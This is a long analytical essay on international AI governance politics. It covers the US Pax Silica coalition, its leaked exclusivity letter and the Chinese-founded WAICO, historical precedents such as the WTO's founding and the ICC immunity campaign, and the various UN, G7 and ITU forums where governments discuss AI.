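If each state expects the other two to sign, it expects the rival body to fail whether or not it signs too. The right to join that body is then worthless, and each state will give it up for a token payment. All three may sign even though each would have had 10 if all had refused.

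States that act together can reject token payments. The sponsor must then offer two of them 10 each, and the third gets nothing. The price rises further if the states can share money among themselves. Any two could set up the body and divide 20, so the sponsor must give every pair at least 20. The cheapest way is to pay each of the three states 10.

Suppose the sponsor approaches the states in turn, and blocking is worth 25 to it. If the first state refuses, the sponsor needs both of the others, and each can hold out for 10. The sponsor would pay this, since 20 is less than 25. The first state therefore cannot save the body by refusing, so it signs for almost nothing. The second state does the same, because if it refused, the sponsor would pay the third state 10. The sponsor's willingness to pay 20 lets it get both promises for almost nothing.

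If blocking is worth only 15, the sponsor will give up if the first state refuses, because it would not pay 20. The first state can now save the body by refusing, so it demands 10 for its promise. Once it has signed, the sponsor needs only one more signature and would pay up to 15 for it. The second state knows that the third would accept 10 if it refused, so it signs for almost nothing, and the sponsor pays about 10 in total.

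The sponsor that cares more about the outcome pays less, as long as the states know how much it cares. Washington could therefore gain from a reputation for being willing to pay or punish, even if it never does either.

Spier and Claudia Landeo tested a version of the contract model in a laboratory, with people playing the seller and the buyers (*Naked Exclusion: An Experimental Study of Contracts with Externalities*, 2009). When the buyers could send each other non-binding messages, the seller made more generous offers and kept the newcomer out less often. But exclusion became more common again when the seller could also offer each buyer different terms. States that consult one another may still be vulnerable to a good private offer to one of them.

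The model assumes that a promise not to join is binding, like a commercial contract that a court can enforce, but a new government can usually reverse a diplomatic pledge. The model also leaves out the rival sponsor, which could make counter-offers. The low prices also depend on the rival body being close to failure. Suppose it already has 38 members and needs 20. The sponsor must then persuade 19 to leave. If each expects most of the others to stay, each will want the full 10, and blocking will cost 190.

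### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement

The American campaign so far involves three published texts and one leaked draft.

| Text | Date | Signatories | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Cooperation on AI supply chains |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | Shared support for AI development |
| Draft letter | Reported in August 2026 | None; addressed to the 35 | Pax Silica members to stay out of competing initiatives |
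| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | 10 on the first day | Joint protection of technology and infrastructure |

Pax Silica is a non-binding grouping that covers minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and AI infrastructure. Its founders were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers saw it as a semiconductor club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the supply chain, while the State Department consistently described it as an AI initiative.

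Pax Silica gained nine new parties at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) lists them as the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands, Greece, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Panama and Kazakhstan. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed the initiative, also announced benefits for partners, including a training programme with Stanford University, an application, backed by $50 million of American money, to speed up shipments of AI-related goods, and an economic security zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies.

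The 35 governments that signed the AI Opportunity Statement at the summit accepted less. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second Pax Silica Summit* (2026) describes the statement as a shared understanding on promoting innovation and cooperation. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A signatory could still support an international test for dangerous models, but Washington could cite the statement against any proposal it considered too strict.

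In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, written after the summit, Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America found that the grouping had produced few tangible outcomes. He warned that the approach would fail unless partners saw clear benefits, but still considered it the best-placed initiative of its kind for sustaining American technological leadership. So few results weaken an exclusivity demand, because a country has little to fear from exclusion if membership has not yet brought it anything.

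### The draft letter and Kazakhstan

Reuters reported the letter on 14 August, citing an American official and an undated internal draft (carried by CNA as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*). In the draft, officials described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment and wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It said countries could not combine this commitment with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China or WAICO.

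The letter would have gone to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Only 25 parties had signed the Pax Silica Declaration by then, so at least ten of the recipients were outside the coalition. Washington could not expel them, but it would have used the letter to warn them that they might not be invited later if they joined WAICO.

Kazakhstan was the only known member of both Pax Silica and WAICO. It joined Pax Silica on 25 June, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*, and its government said membership could bring investment, technology transfer, AI infrastructure and high-tech manufacturing. Three weeks later it signed the WAICO agreement. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published in October, explains that the country needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules.

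Expelling Kazakhstan would also hurt the United States. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors. It also produces copper, titanium and other metals, and a company there plans to make gallium, which some chips require. Kazakhstan could still sell to the United States after being expelled, but Washington would find it harder to secure new mines and processing plants. Kazakhstan could therefore reasonably doubt that the United States would carry out the threat.

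It was also unclear what Kazakhstan would have to give up. The draft condition applied to initiatives whose "expectations" conflicted with those of Pax Silica, but WAICO had hardly begun work and had published few expectations of its members. The Times of Central Asia suggests checking whether anything Kazakhstan has agreed to do through WAICO affects particular Pax Silica projects. Under that test, Kazakhstan might be able to keep both memberships and accept restrictions on a few sensitive projects.

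In the exclusion model, Washington's best opportunity came before the first governments signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026, when potential members could not be sure that others would join. By the time the letter leaked, no single state's refusal could stop the organisation, and Washington could no longer rely on states' fear of joining alone.

### American and Chinese reasons

The American argument starts with trust, because Pax Silica members are supposed to develop joint projects and coordinate export controls, which may involve sharing information about weaknesses in their supply chains. The official who spoke to Reuters found it hard to see how a country could be a credible partner in this work while also joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision for AI. China had also used its near-monopolies over critical minerals to retaliate in the tariff war, which gave Washington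 a reason to want reliable suppliers. According to CNA, the United States also hopes to deny China resources for building the most advanced AI, which could be used for military or economic dominance.

These reasons support controlling what partners do with sensitive technology more strongly than they support a rule against joining WAICO. Joining WAICO does not give China access to American chips, and a country could pass on technology without joining anything. Washington might still want a membership rule because membership is public, whereas a government's handling of chips is often hard to check.

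China objects to the demand itself. Its embassy in Washington told Reuters that such actions would "only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests". The Next Web reports that in a position paper for a UN meeting in July, China argued that countries should respect each other's "digital sovereignty" and that each has the right to choose its own path in developing AI. On that view, a foreign government should not decide which AI organisation Kazakhstan may join.

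Chinese commentators also make an economic argument. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies told Global Times, a Chinese state-owned newspaper, that Washington was "drawing a digital curtain" to divide the world market. He warned that the result could be two sets of AI standards, with the whole world bearing the cost. He has a point about the cost, since companies selling to both sides would have to meet both sets. But China would benefit from open membership in any case, since many of the countries it wants to recruit already have ties with Washington.

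China is not known to ban WAICO members from joining Pax Silica, so its objection to exclusive groupings is consistent with its own rules. But it does use other countries' dependence on it in other ways. It has controls on minerals, and CNA reports that Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to some of its leading AI models.

American officials deny that Pax Silica is meant to isolate any one country. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that officials at the launch said its purpose was to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could exploit that reliance to apply pressure. The published texts are consistent with the denial, but the draft letter is harder to reconcile with it, even though it does not name China.

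### From the letter to the San Francisco Declaration

There is no public sign that Washington sent the letter. The Times of Central Asia noted on 21 August that the State Department had not publicly adopted the draft's position, and The Next Web described the letter as unsent at about the same time. November's reports about Pax Silica do not mention the letter. Diplomats may have delivered the message privately, and all 35 governments had in any case learned from the leak what some American officials wanted. The State Department would not comment, so it remained free to pursue the demand or drop it.

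No state is known to have changed course. In October, RUSI still counted Kazakhstan as a member of both groupings. Most of WAICO's later members joined before the leak, so its growth is little evidence of whether the threat deterred anyone. Neither membership list would show which governments quietly decided against joining WAICO, and many of the 35 would probably have stayed out even without a letter. Pax Silica has also grown slightly, to 26 countries and the European Union, and still includes Kazakhstan.

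The United States took a different approach on 15 November, when it signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with nine Pax Silica partners: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the declaration. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* reports that Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign within days. Anews adds the European Commission to the list.

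The signatories agreed that their economic security depends on protecting sensitive technology that would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage, if they stole or acquired it. They said the same of critical infrastructure on which AI supply chains depend, such as ports, energy systems and communications networks. They also resolved to set up working groups, and the five proposed cover policies that favour innovation, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation, secure hubs for trade and investment, and security and resilience.

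The Declaration has no clause about membership of other organisations, and it names no hostile actor. A source told Korea JoongAng Daily that the text did not single out China. But VOA reports that Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, when asked about the agreement, said China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed and exclusive groupings.

A country in WAICO could in principle sign the San Francisco Declaration and protect the technologies it covers. That commitment is closer to Washington's stated concern than the letter was, and a government could make it without publicly abandoning China. It also gives the United States a quieter way to divide its partners. If the working groups produce investment or early information, Washington can bring in the countries it trusts and leave Kazakhstan in the wider coalition. Kazakhstan was not among the first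 ten, but neither were more than half of Pax Silica's members, so its absence does not show that Washington has done this.

The new text is no stronger legally than the old one. It contains no penalties and leaves each participant to enforce its own policies. Washington also has not kept all its benefits for loyal partners. Bean notes that a later phase of the shipping project would cover Indonesia, which had not joined Pax Silica. Indonesia was one of WAICO's first signatories, so the United States may end up offering a WAICO member some Pax Silica benefits without asking it to leave WAICO.

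### Latin America after Cancún

The United States had some success with selective offers in 2003. That August, it agreed with the European Union on a joint approach to farm trade before a WTO meeting in Cancún, Mexico. Brazil, India and other developing countries thought the approach did too little to reduce rich countries' subsidies. Twenty of them submitted a rival text and became known as the G20, which is unrelated to the later forum of large economies. Egypt, Indonesia and Nigeria soon joined them. The Cancún talks collapsed on 14 September.

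Robert Zoellick, the US trade representative, wrote a week later that America would not wait for "won't-do" countries and would seek trade agreements with willing partners. Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for trade, said he would take note of how countries had behaved at Cancún. El Salvador left the group around the time of the meeting, and Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Guatemala and Peru followed within weeks.

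All six wanted better access to the American market. Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala were already negotiating a Central American trade agreement with Washington, and the other three hoped to begin talks. In November the United States announced it would open negotiations with the Andean countries. By contrast, Chile and Mexico stayed in the G20. Mexico already had a trade agreement with the United States, and Chile's was complete and about to take effect, so Washington had less to withhold from them.

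The condition did not apply to every country. Thailand stayed in the G20, yet President George W. Bush announced plans for trade talks with it in October 2003. Some of the Latin American governments that left may also have doubted the group's position, so the prospect of a trade agreement may have been only one of their reasons for leaving.

Six of the 23 countries had left, but the coalition survived. Brazil, India, China and South Africa stayed, Tanzania and Zimbabwe joined, and the group had 19 members at the end of the year. In July 2004 Brazil and India were among the five parties that negotiated the core of a new framework for farm trade, in which WTO members agreed in principle to eliminate export subsidies. Amrita Narlikar and Diana Tussie, in *The G20 at the Cancun Ministerial* (2004), attribute the group's cohesion partly to lessons from earlier coalitions of developing countries.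 Ecuador, Guatemala and Peru later rejoined.

Washington had detached the members that were easiest to move, and none was pivotal. The reward was also much larger than any offered in Pax Silica so far. An agreement with the United States could determine whether a Central American clothing factory stayed open, and Washington could grant or refuse it without asking an ally. China has a similar advantage over countries that sell it most of their minerals or farm products, though it has not publicly threatened to punish members of Pax Silica.

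### The immunity agreements

The United States relied more on threats in its campaign over the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. It feared politically motivated prosecutions of its soldiers and officials, so from 2002 it asked governments to sign bilateral immunity agreements, in which they promised not to surrender Americans to the court. It based these agreements on Article 98 of the court's founding treaty, which prevents the court from requesting a surrender that would breach certain other agreements. Many European lawyers doubted that the article covered promises this broad.

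Congress passed a law in August 2002 that barred military aid to the court's members from the following July. NATO members and several other close allies were exempt, and the president could waive the ban for countries that signed an immunity agreement. On 1 July 2003 the administration suspended aid to 35 countries. A later law put some economic aid at risk as well.

By 2005 the United States had about 100 agreements, while more than 50 governments had publicly refused. The campaign was less effective against the court's supporters than the total suggests. Fewer than half of the court's roughly 100 members had signed, and many of the other signatures came from countries that had never joined and so gave up little by signing.

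In *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (2007), the political scientist Judith Kelley studied the refusals. The American request was an unusual test because it pressed states to break a promise they had already made. She found that members of the court were more likely to refuse if they valued the court and had a strong rule of law at home. She concludes that some governments kept their commitment because they thought they ought to, even when they risked losing aid. Countries with a strong rule of law are often richer and less dependent on American help, so it is hard to isolate the effect of principle completely.

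States' choices also depended on what a rival sponsor could offer. Romania signed an agreement with Washington in August 2002, while it was negotiating to join the European Union, but put off ratification after the EU objected. EU membership was worth more to Romania than anything Washington was likely to offer or withdraw. Bulgaria, Slovakia and the Baltic states, which were also preparing to join the EU, refused to sign, and Washington suspended their aid.

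The penalties also hurt the United States. Eleven Latin American countries lost access to American military training, and the general in charge of US forces in the region told Congress that China was offering training instead. In March 2006 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice compared the policy to "shooting ourselves in the foot". The president restored training for 21 countries that autumn, and Congress had repealed the restrictions on military aid by early 2008.

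The court passed the 60 ratifications it needed in April 2002, before the campaign began, and had 100 members by the end of 2005. But each agreement gave Americans some protection in one more country, whatever other governments did, so the United States did not need the court to collapse. Washington would gain much less if one small member left WAICO, unless that country had minerals or technology Washington particularly wanted.

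Kelley's finding also suggests that a government told to choose between two coalitions may leave the one to which it is less firmly bound. WAICO rests on a treaty, while Pax Silica rests on non-binding declarations, so a government that takes its legal obligations seriously would find it easier to leave Pax Silica than to abandon a treaty it had ratified. Signatories that have not yet ratified the WAICO agreement can still delay, as Romania did, without formally withdrawing or admitting that they have given in to American pressure.

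## Moving the negotiation to another forum

A government that expects to lose in one organisation can try forum shifting, which means moving the negotiation to a body whose members or rules favour it, or creating such a body. Unlike a side payment or a threat, forum shifting can work without changing any other government's position, because the government looks for a body where its existing supporters are enough to win.

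### Comparing forums

A government considering another forum compares each body's membership, voting rules and permitted subjects. Suppose 25 states support a draft test for AI models. In the UN General Assembly, the draft would need 97 votes if all 193 members voted yes or no. In a body of 36 that includes 24 of the supporters and decides by two-thirds, their votes would be just enough to pass it. If the 25 founded their own organisation, they could adopt the draft unanimously, but the other 168 states would not have committed to it.

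The subjects a forum covers determine which concessions governments can exchange there. Until the mid-1980s, rich and developing countries argued about patents mainly at the World Intellectual Property Organization, where each state has one vote and the rich countries had little to offer in return for stricter rules. The United States and its allies then brought patents into trade talks, where they could offer access to their markets for clothing and crops.

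A government can move to another existing body, found a new one, or stay and block decisions. Blocking works where decisions need consensus or where the body depends on the government's money or technology, but it works poorly where a majority can go ahead anyway.

In *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane define such moves as cases where a coalition unhappy with one international institution turns to another whose rules conflict with those of the first or significantly change them. They call this regime shifting if the second institution already exists and competitive regime creation if the coalition founds it. Germany, for example, led the creation of the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009 because the new agency's supporters thought the older International Energy Agency favoured fossil fuels and nuclear power. A coalition with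 a credible alternative may also win reforms by threatening to use it. The definition excludes a state that leaves an organisation and acts alone.

### Why outsiders may join reluctantly

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued in *Ruling the World* (2000) that states sometimes join a new body they wish had never existed. Suppose a state gets a benefit of 10 from the existing arrangement. Other states then abandon that arrangement and set up a new body, and the first state now gets 4 if it stays out and 7 if it joins. It joins, but it is 3 worse off than before. Gruber calls the founders' advantage "go-it-alone power". They do not have to threaten the outsider, because they have already removed the option it liked best.

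Gruber's main examples include the North American Free Trade Agreement. Canada and the United States agreed on free trade in 1988, which put Mexican exporters at a disadvantage and threatened to divert investment to Canada. Mexico asked for its own agreement in 1990. He thinks Mexico's government would have preferred the situation before 1988. Other scholars reply that President Carlos Salinas wanted a treaty to make his economic reforms hard to reverse, in which case Mexico may have gained from joining. Mexico's decision to join is consistent with both accounts.

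Go-it-alone power requires that the new body make outsiders worse off. In the restraint model described earlier, outsiders benefit when members restrain themselves, so being left out gives a state no reason to join. An agreement to limit dangerous AI models would therefore put little pressure on outsiders by itself, but it could put a great deal of pressure on them if it also reserved advanced chips for its members.

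### How the United States and Europe replaced the GATT

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 governed most trade in goods for almost half a century. Its members normally decided by consensus, so developing countries could stop new obligations from applying to them. In the Tokyo Round, which ended in 1979, the rich countries got around this by writing separate codes on subjects such as subsidies and technical standards. Most developing countries did not sign most of the codes, but they kept their existing rights, including the right to the lowest tariffs each member gave any other.

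The United States and the European Community wanted the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, to go further and set rules on patents, services and foreign investment. Brazil and India led the resistance. Another set of optional codes would have left out many of the countries whose laws the United States and the Community most wanted to change.

Richard Steinberg, a legal scholar, describes their solution in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002). By 1990 the two had agreed on a plan that some American officials privately called "the power play". It worked as follows:

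1. Negotiators would put all the main agreements, old and new, into one package.
2. A country could join a new organisation, later named the WTO, only by accepting the whole package.
3. The United States and the European Community would join it and withdraw from the GATT of 1947.
4. They would then owe nothing under the old agreement to a country that refused the package.

A country could still say no, but it would lose its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets. The consensus rule did not help, because a country could not keep the United States and the Community in the GATT by blocking consensus.

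Governments signed the package in Marrakesh in April 1994, and the WTO opened the following January. The old GATT continued alongside it for a year and then ended. Nearly all GATT members had joined the WTO within about two years. By joining, developing countries accepted minimum standards for patents, including patents on medicines, which many had refused to grant.

Steinberg also argues that powerful states keep a consensus rule, even though they can evade it, because formal equality helps them learn what other governments want and makes the result look more legitimate. He finds that bargaining in trade rounds tends to respect the rules at first and reflect market power by the end.

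The case fits Gruber's argument, though developing countries also got some benefits from the package. The rich countries agreed to phase out their quotas on clothing and textiles over ten years. The WTO also gave smaller members a stronger procedure for settling disputes, which limited the United States' ability to impose trade penalties unilaterally. By then several developing countries had begun opening their economies for their own reasons. Some members probably preferred the whole package to the old GATT, while others joined because the old GATT was about to disappear.

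Those who lost on patents later shifted forums themselves. In *Regime Shifting* (2004), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer shows how developing countries and campaigners took the issue to bodies dealing with biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights. They then brought the ideas they developed there back to the WTO. In 2001 its members declared that the patent rules should not prevent governments from protecting public health.

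### Mining the deep seabed

The American position was weaker in the dispute over metals on the deep ocean floor. The UN conference on the law of the sea, which opened in 1973, agreed that these minerals were the common heritage of mankind. Part XI of its draft convention would create an international authority to license mining and an international company, the Enterprise, to mine on behalf of all states. Private companies would have to sell their technology to the Enterprise on request, and the authority would limit production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

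The Reagan administration objected to these terms and to letting other states amend them later without American consent. In April 1982 the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and Britain and West Germany abstained.

By then several industrial countries had started to build an alternative. The United States and West Germany passed laws in 1980 that let them license their own companies, and Britain, France and Japan followed. In 1984 these five, together with Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands, agreed not to license mining in areas already assigned to one another's companies. Developing countries considered such claims illegal.

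The alternative did not produce any commercial mining. Metal prices were low, and a company would have had to invest heavily at a site that most countries did not recognise as its own. By November 1993 the UN convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect a year later, but almost all came from developing countries. The UN authority would therefore have opened without most of the states that had the money and technology to mine.

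The UN secretary-general had begun informal talks on Part XI in 1990. They led to an agreement that the General Assembly adopted in July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. It changed the terms substantially:

| Subject | Convention of 1982 | Agreement of 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Companies must sell it to the Enterprise on request | No compulsory transfer |
| Production | Limits to protect mines on land | No such limits |
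| The Enterprise | States help to finance its first mine | It begins with joint ventures, without compulsory state funding |
| Decisions in the authority's council | Special majorities | Groups of major consumers or investors can block |
| The United States | No guaranteed council seat | A seat for the largest economy if it joins |

The 1994 text was formally an agreement on "implementing" Part XI, but it prevails wherever the two conflict. Any state that joined the convention afterwards also had to accept the agreement. Germany, Italy, France, Japan and Britain all joined within three years.

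It is hard to say how much the separate arrangements contributed to this result. Poor prospects for mining had also made the original terms less worth defending, and many governments had become more favourable to private business since 1982. The industrial states' refusal to pay for the authority was probably more effective than their own licensing scheme, under which no mine opened.

The concessions also failed to bring in the United States. President Clinton signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate never approved the convention. The 1980 American law remained in force, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under it. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary within days. The United States still had the outside option it had created during the negotiations, more than thirty years after other countries changed the rules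 partly to suit it.

### Where governments discuss AI

Within a few years, governments began several processes on AI, with different members and powers. There is no single established body for a dissatisfied state to leave.

| Forum | Who takes part | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | Seven rich democracies and the European Union | Voluntary principles and company reports |
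| Council of Europe convention | European states and others that sign, including the United States | Binding duties, after ratification |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya | Joint tests and shared methods |
| G20 | 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union | Political declarations |
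| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving as individuals | Annual assessments of the evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and other groups | A summary by the co-chairs |
| ITU | 194 member states, with companies as non-voting members | Voluntary technical standards |

China belongs to the G20, the UN and ITU, and it founded WAICO. It does not belong to the G7 or the network, and it has not signed the Council of Europe convention. The United States has signed the convention and belongs to all these groupings except WAICO, so its opposition to global governance of AI is selective.

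The G7 began the Hiroshima process in May 2023 and published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. The OECD runs a framework through which companies voluntarily report how they follow the code. Twenty organisations had reported by mid-2025, according to the OECD's *How Are AI Developers Managing Risks?* (2025). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes an updated version of the framework that uses more sources of data, and efforts to spread the OECD's existing classification of AI incidents.

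The Council of Europe's convention has more legal force and a narrower scope. It exempts national security, and governments can either apply its duties directly to private companies or deal with those companies by other means. It needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from Council of Europe members. American negotiators helped write it, although the United States is only an observer there. In January 2023 the news site Euractiv reported that they had persuaded the others to move drafting into a group within the Council of Europe reserved for potential signatories, which excluded civil society organisations.

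The network first met in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and adopted its present name in December 2025. It brings together government bodies that test advanced models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In an early exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model to learn how differences in method affect results. The network cannot order a company to change a model, but its work is closer than any other forum's to the technical work that a frontier AI safety agreement would need.

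The United States stayed away from the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, partly because of disputes with the South African hosts, and the other members went ahead without it. The leaders' declaration called for AI that is "human-centered" and "development-oriented", according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. The declaration does not commit anyone to anything specific. The Atlantic Council credits it more to India, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia than to China.

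The United States took over the G20 presidency for 2026 and made AI one of its themes. President Trump also announced that he would not invite South Africa. The G20 has no charter or permanent secretariat, so its host has considerable influence over the agenda and who attends.

### American opposition at the United Nations

The UN panel and Dialogue grew out of a September 2024 report by a UN advisory body. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, and the General Assembly approved both in August 2025 without a vote. The panel summarises research and does not prescribe policy. Neither body covers military AI.

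The United States did not block that decision, but a month later White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that it rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* takes the American reasons from his speech and the administration's AI Action Plan. The administration believes that international bodies tend to promote burdensome regulation and cultural aims that conflict with American values, and that Chinese influence in them is growing. Kratsios also called concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation". The administration would rather spread American standards by exporting American technology.

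He repeated the point at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents this rejection as a way to pursue "real AI sovereignty", in which countries build their own AI capacity with American technology.

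That month the United States requested a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

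The Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. Newsday reported that European allies voted for the list. The other 72 UN members did not record a vote, so the result is better evidence of how isolated the United States was among voting countries than of how strongly the rest support the panel.

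Governments that voted yes wanted different things from the panel. Uruguay, speaking for the G77, a large group of developing countries, asked for a fair part in shaping AI governance. China wanted the panel to make capacity building a core issue. The European Union stressed scientific independence, and Britain asked the experts to publish their procedures for handling evidence and disagreement.

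China says it wants to use the UN because every country should have a say and AI governance should not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". It also wants standards to come from international consensus and objects to technological barriers, an apparent reference to American export controls. According to CSIS, China also has a strategic motive, because UN decisions would dilute American influence and earn China goodwill. Both motives could be real, since a forum in which each developing country has a voice suits a government that has worked for years to win their support.

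The American warning about regulation overstates what these two UN bodies can do, since neither can adopt a binding rule. A sceptical government could still fear that their reports will shape later treaties or other countries' laws. American officials are open to some cooperation elsewhere. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a State Department official opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms". The administration's plan likewise supports work among "likeminded nations". Washington objects mainly to the membership of a universal forum and to what its members might do together.

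### What the Geneva Dialogue produced

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended. The United States sent working-level officials, according to Brookings.

The meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, rather than a text that governments negotiated. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw views converging:

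- AI can help development if countries weigh its benefits against its risks and build their own capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine who can develop and govern AI.
- Human rights, especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

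None of this specifies a test, a limit or a duty to report. The agreement on human rights is also weaker than the summary suggests. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement from the G77 and China, while statements from the European Union, Australia and Uruguay explicitly referred to human rights law. Uruguay had spoken for the G77 in February, so a country that speaks for a bloc may want more than the bloc can agree on.

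The scholars see universal access to AI as the subject most likely to produce real commitments. Brookings reports that in consultations before the meeting, governments ranked capacity building first, while nearly every other group of participants ranked safety first. A forum that includes almost every government will therefore tend to spend its time on access, which is what most of its members need. That makes the Dialogue a poor place to negotiate limits on the most capable models.

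The scientific panel may be more useful for safety. Its preliminary report, presented in Geneva, covers biological risks, effects on jobs and threats to people's autonomy, and identifies gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a model. Participants at a Brookings meeting later that month thought it listed similar problems to the separate International AI Safety Report. Governments that cannot agree on rules could at least start from similar evidence.

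The Dialogue will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. That is the last session under its current mandate, while the panel's members serve until February 2029.

### ITU's conference in Doha

ITU is also a UN agency, but the United States has worked to keep its influence there. On 12 November 2026, member states re-elected the American Doreen Bogdan-Martin as secretary-general with 164 of 173 votes (Business News This Week, *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General*, 2026). The vote took place at ITU's plenipotentiary conference, which sets the agency's strategy and budget every four years.

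According to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026), the 179 participating states agreed by consensus to promote secure and interoperable uses of AI and to help developing countries build skills. They also agreed to support international AI standards and best practices that make information and communication technologies more efficient and resilient.

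This gives ITU a political basis for more AI standards, but the last phrase ties that work to communications. ITU's previous AI resolution, adopted in Bucharest in 2022, made the same connection in its title. A government that wanted ITU to set danger thresholds for frontier models would first have to persuade others that the subject belonged there.

China has already prepared for an expansion of ITU's work. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026), by Chris Stokel-Walker, a journalist who attended ITU's AI summit in July, describes new projects there. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is leading work to turn the benchmark standard F.748.44 into an international testing system. Chinese experts also lead a new group on embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines. Bilel Jamoussi, an ITU official, argued at the summit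 that standards were the most practical place to start cooperating on AI governance.

An American secretary-general has limited power over these groups, just as her Chinese predecessor could not save the facial recognition draft. The United States and its allies have to follow the ITU's work closely to object to a standard in time, which is harder for an administration that doubts the value of global standards.

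### Speed, duplication and legitimacy

Small groups of willing states can agree quickly. The G7 took about five months to produce its code. At the UN, 22 months passed between the advisory body's report and the first Dialogue, which adopted no rules. The law of the sea conference spent nine years on its convention, and governments needed another 12 to fix Part XI and bring the convention into force. The comparison somewhat overstates the G7's advantage, since governments commit to much less in a voluntary code than in a treaty.

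Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, defended going ahead in small groups, saying in Geneva that governments need not wait for all 193 members before protecting children from AI (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Coalitions from several regions had advanced climate and human rights policy in the same way.

Separate forums can leave companies and governments with several versions of the same rule. For example, if one incident-reporting system counts near misses and another counts only actual harm, the first might record ten incidents in a month and the second only two. Nobody could tell from the totals whether AI had become more dangerous. California and New York have coordinated their definitions, according to Brookings, but they share a national government and a legal tradition. Testing methods could also diverge if the network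 and the Chinese-led project at ITU each develop their own.

Attending more forums also takes more money and staff. The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti and the political scientist George Downs argue in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that powerful states benefit from fragmented international law, because weaker states find it harder to form coalitions across many small negotiations, while a powerful state can abandon any negotiation that goes against it. China can staff a G20 meeting, several ITU groups and a UN dialogue at once, whereas a small ministry may have to choose one.

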